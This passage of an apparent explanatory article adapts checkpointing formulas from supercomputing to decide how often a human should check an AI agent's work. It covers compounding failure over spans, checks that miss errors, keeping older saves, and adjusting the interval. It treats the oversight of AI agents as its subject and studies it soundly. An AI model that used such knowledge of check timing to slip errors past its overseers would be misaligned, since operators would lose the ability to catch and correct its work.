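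Checking at the 99 percent horizon makes sense for automatic checks that run in a second, such as a program that tests each change the agent makes. It can also make sense for a one-minute check on work where damage grows very quickly. If a human check took ten minutes and happened after every two minutes of work, the operator would spend five hours checking each hour of work. The two-minute figure is also only a guess. At 19 seconds, the value from METR's standard curve, the operator would need six times as many checks.

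None of the three horizons protects against an act that does all its damage at once.

### What happens over several spans

Checking an agent's work improves the result only if someone corrects the mistakes found. Suppose a job consists of five spans, each depending on the one before, and the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If a person checks the work after every span and notes any mistakes but lets the agent continue without correcting them, the chance is still about 33 percent.

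| Success rate in each span | Success over 5 spans | Success over 20 spans |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

An operator who plans to let the agent continue without corrections should look at its success rate for the whole job. To finish five spans 80 percent of the time, the agent would need to complete each one nearly 96 percent of the time.

Alenezi also gives a 36 percent chance of completing 20 steps at 95 percent each, and considers such calculations an upper bound because one mistake can lead to more. But the true figure can also be higher. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with a 95 percent chance of completing each span, and half are hard, with a 65 percent chance. The average for a single span is still 80 percent, but the agent completes all five spans in 44 percent of jobs, because its successes are concentrated in the easy ones.

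Even partial correction helps considerably. If a person repairs half of the failed spans before the agent continues, the success rate per span rises from 80 to 90 percent, and the success rate for the job rises from 33 to 59 percent. If they repair every failed span, the job always succeeds, but the repairs take extra work. The person may have to do that work, since an agent that has failed a task once will often fail it again.

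### Checks that miss mistakes

Real checks miss some errors. A check's recall is the share of errors it finds. Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) report in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* that one simple program for detecting corrupted data has a recall of about 0.5, with almost no false alarms.

Suppose a person also catches half of an agent's mistakes at each check, and has the same chance of catching the rest at every later check. A mistake then survives for two checks on average, so it wastes two spans of work instead of one. The best interval becomes

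W = √(c × r/λ)

where r is the recall. For the example agent, a recall of 0.5 shortens the interval from 56 minutes to 40, and the cost of checks and lost work rises from 21 to 30 minutes per hour of work. If d is 98, the interval drops from eight minutes to less than five, because an overlooked mistake also does damage for much longer.

The assumption about later checks may be too generous. A reviewer who accepts a false premise in the agent's plan has little reason to question it an hour later, so more checks by the same person may find nothing new. However, Benoit and colleagues study errors that grow as a computation continues and become easier to detect. An agent's mistake could also become easier to detect over time, for example when later parts of a program fail to work with an earlier one.

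If a check can miss errors, the operator also needs older versions of the work. In the simplest scheme that Benoit and colleagues consider, an error can stay hidden for only a limited time, and the program keeps its last two saves. If a check finds no error, the program can rely on the newer save and erase the older one. If it finds one, the program returns to the older save, because the newer one may contain the error.

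Two saves aren't enough if mistakes stay hidden for longer. Aupy and colleagues give a formula for the maximum chance that a mistake is older than every save kept. If mistakes take two hours to find on average and the operator saves the work every 56 minutes, keeping only the last three saves leaves up to a 39 percent chance that all of them contain the mistake. The operator would have to keep 11 saves to bring that maximum below 1 percent.

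For most software work, this problem is easy to solve. Saving a version takes seconds and checking one takes minutes, so the operator can save far more often than they check and keep every version. If the operator can quickly find the last sound version, the agent loses only the work done after the mistake, which is half a span on average. This restores the factor of 2 in the formula and raises the best interval for the example agent from 56 minutes to 79.

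### Work with no useful midpoint

The formula treats every minute as an equally good time to check, but some work can't be judged until it is finished. A program may not run halfway through a major reorganization, and a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the changes are on the right track.

Supercomputers also run chains of tasks in which progress can be saved only when a task finishes. One simple approach, described by Bautista-Gomez and colleagues, is to save at the end of the first task that brings the work since the last save above the calculated interval. An operator with a target of 56 minutes between checks could schedule checks on an agent's work the same way. If the pieces of work take 20, 50, 30 and 40 human minutes, the checks would come after the second and fourth pieces, 70 minutes apart.

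This doesn't work for a single piece of work much longer than the target. If the agent has to do work that would take a person four hours before there is anything to inspect, its chance of success is the rate for four-hour tasks, which is about 66 percent for the example agent on METR's curve. The operator can ask for something a person can judge earlier, such as a written plan or a small working version. If that is impossible, the operator has to accept that about a third of such pieces will fail and make sure the final check can catch the failures.

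Several agents working on one job may need more frequent checks than the formula suggests, because the job has to wait for the slowest. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give an example of 300 parallel ten-hour tasks, each with a 0.5 percent chance of failing. The Young and Daly rule gives an interval of 20 hours, so no task should save before it ends. But at least one task will probably fail and delay the job, and the whole set takes more than 14 hours on average. Four extra saves per task bring the average below 12 hours 45 minutes.

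### Converting to clock time and adjusting the interval

All these intervals are in human task time. If the agent works four times as fast as a person, it does 56 minutes of human work in 14 minutes. Each check still takes the person ten minutes, so if the agent waits during checks, the person spends ten of every 24 minutes checking it and can supervise at most two such agents.

The damage from a mistake often grows with clock time, regardless of how fast the agent works. Suppose a mistake does damage worth 98 minutes of work for every clock minute it goes unnoticed. An agent that works at human speed then needs a check every eight clock minutes. An agent that works four times as fast needs one every four clock minutes, or just under, and between checks it does work that would take a human about 15 minutes.

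An operator with no reliable hazard rate can start with a guess. For computers with an unknown failure rate, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suggest assuming more frequent failures if one occurs before the first save, and less frequent failures only after several intervals without one. They also cite a method that keeps the total time spent saving equal to the total time spent repeating work, because the two should be equal at the best interval.

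The operator of an agent could do this by keeping running totals, in the same units, of time spent on checks and losses from mistakes. If the losses are four times the time spent on checks, the interval is about twice as long as it should be, because the ratio changes with the square of the interval. A handful of failures is too few to rely on, since one more or one fewer would change the ratio considerably. The totals also don't account for a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet, so months of minor mistakes don't justify dropping the approval requirement for irreversible acts.
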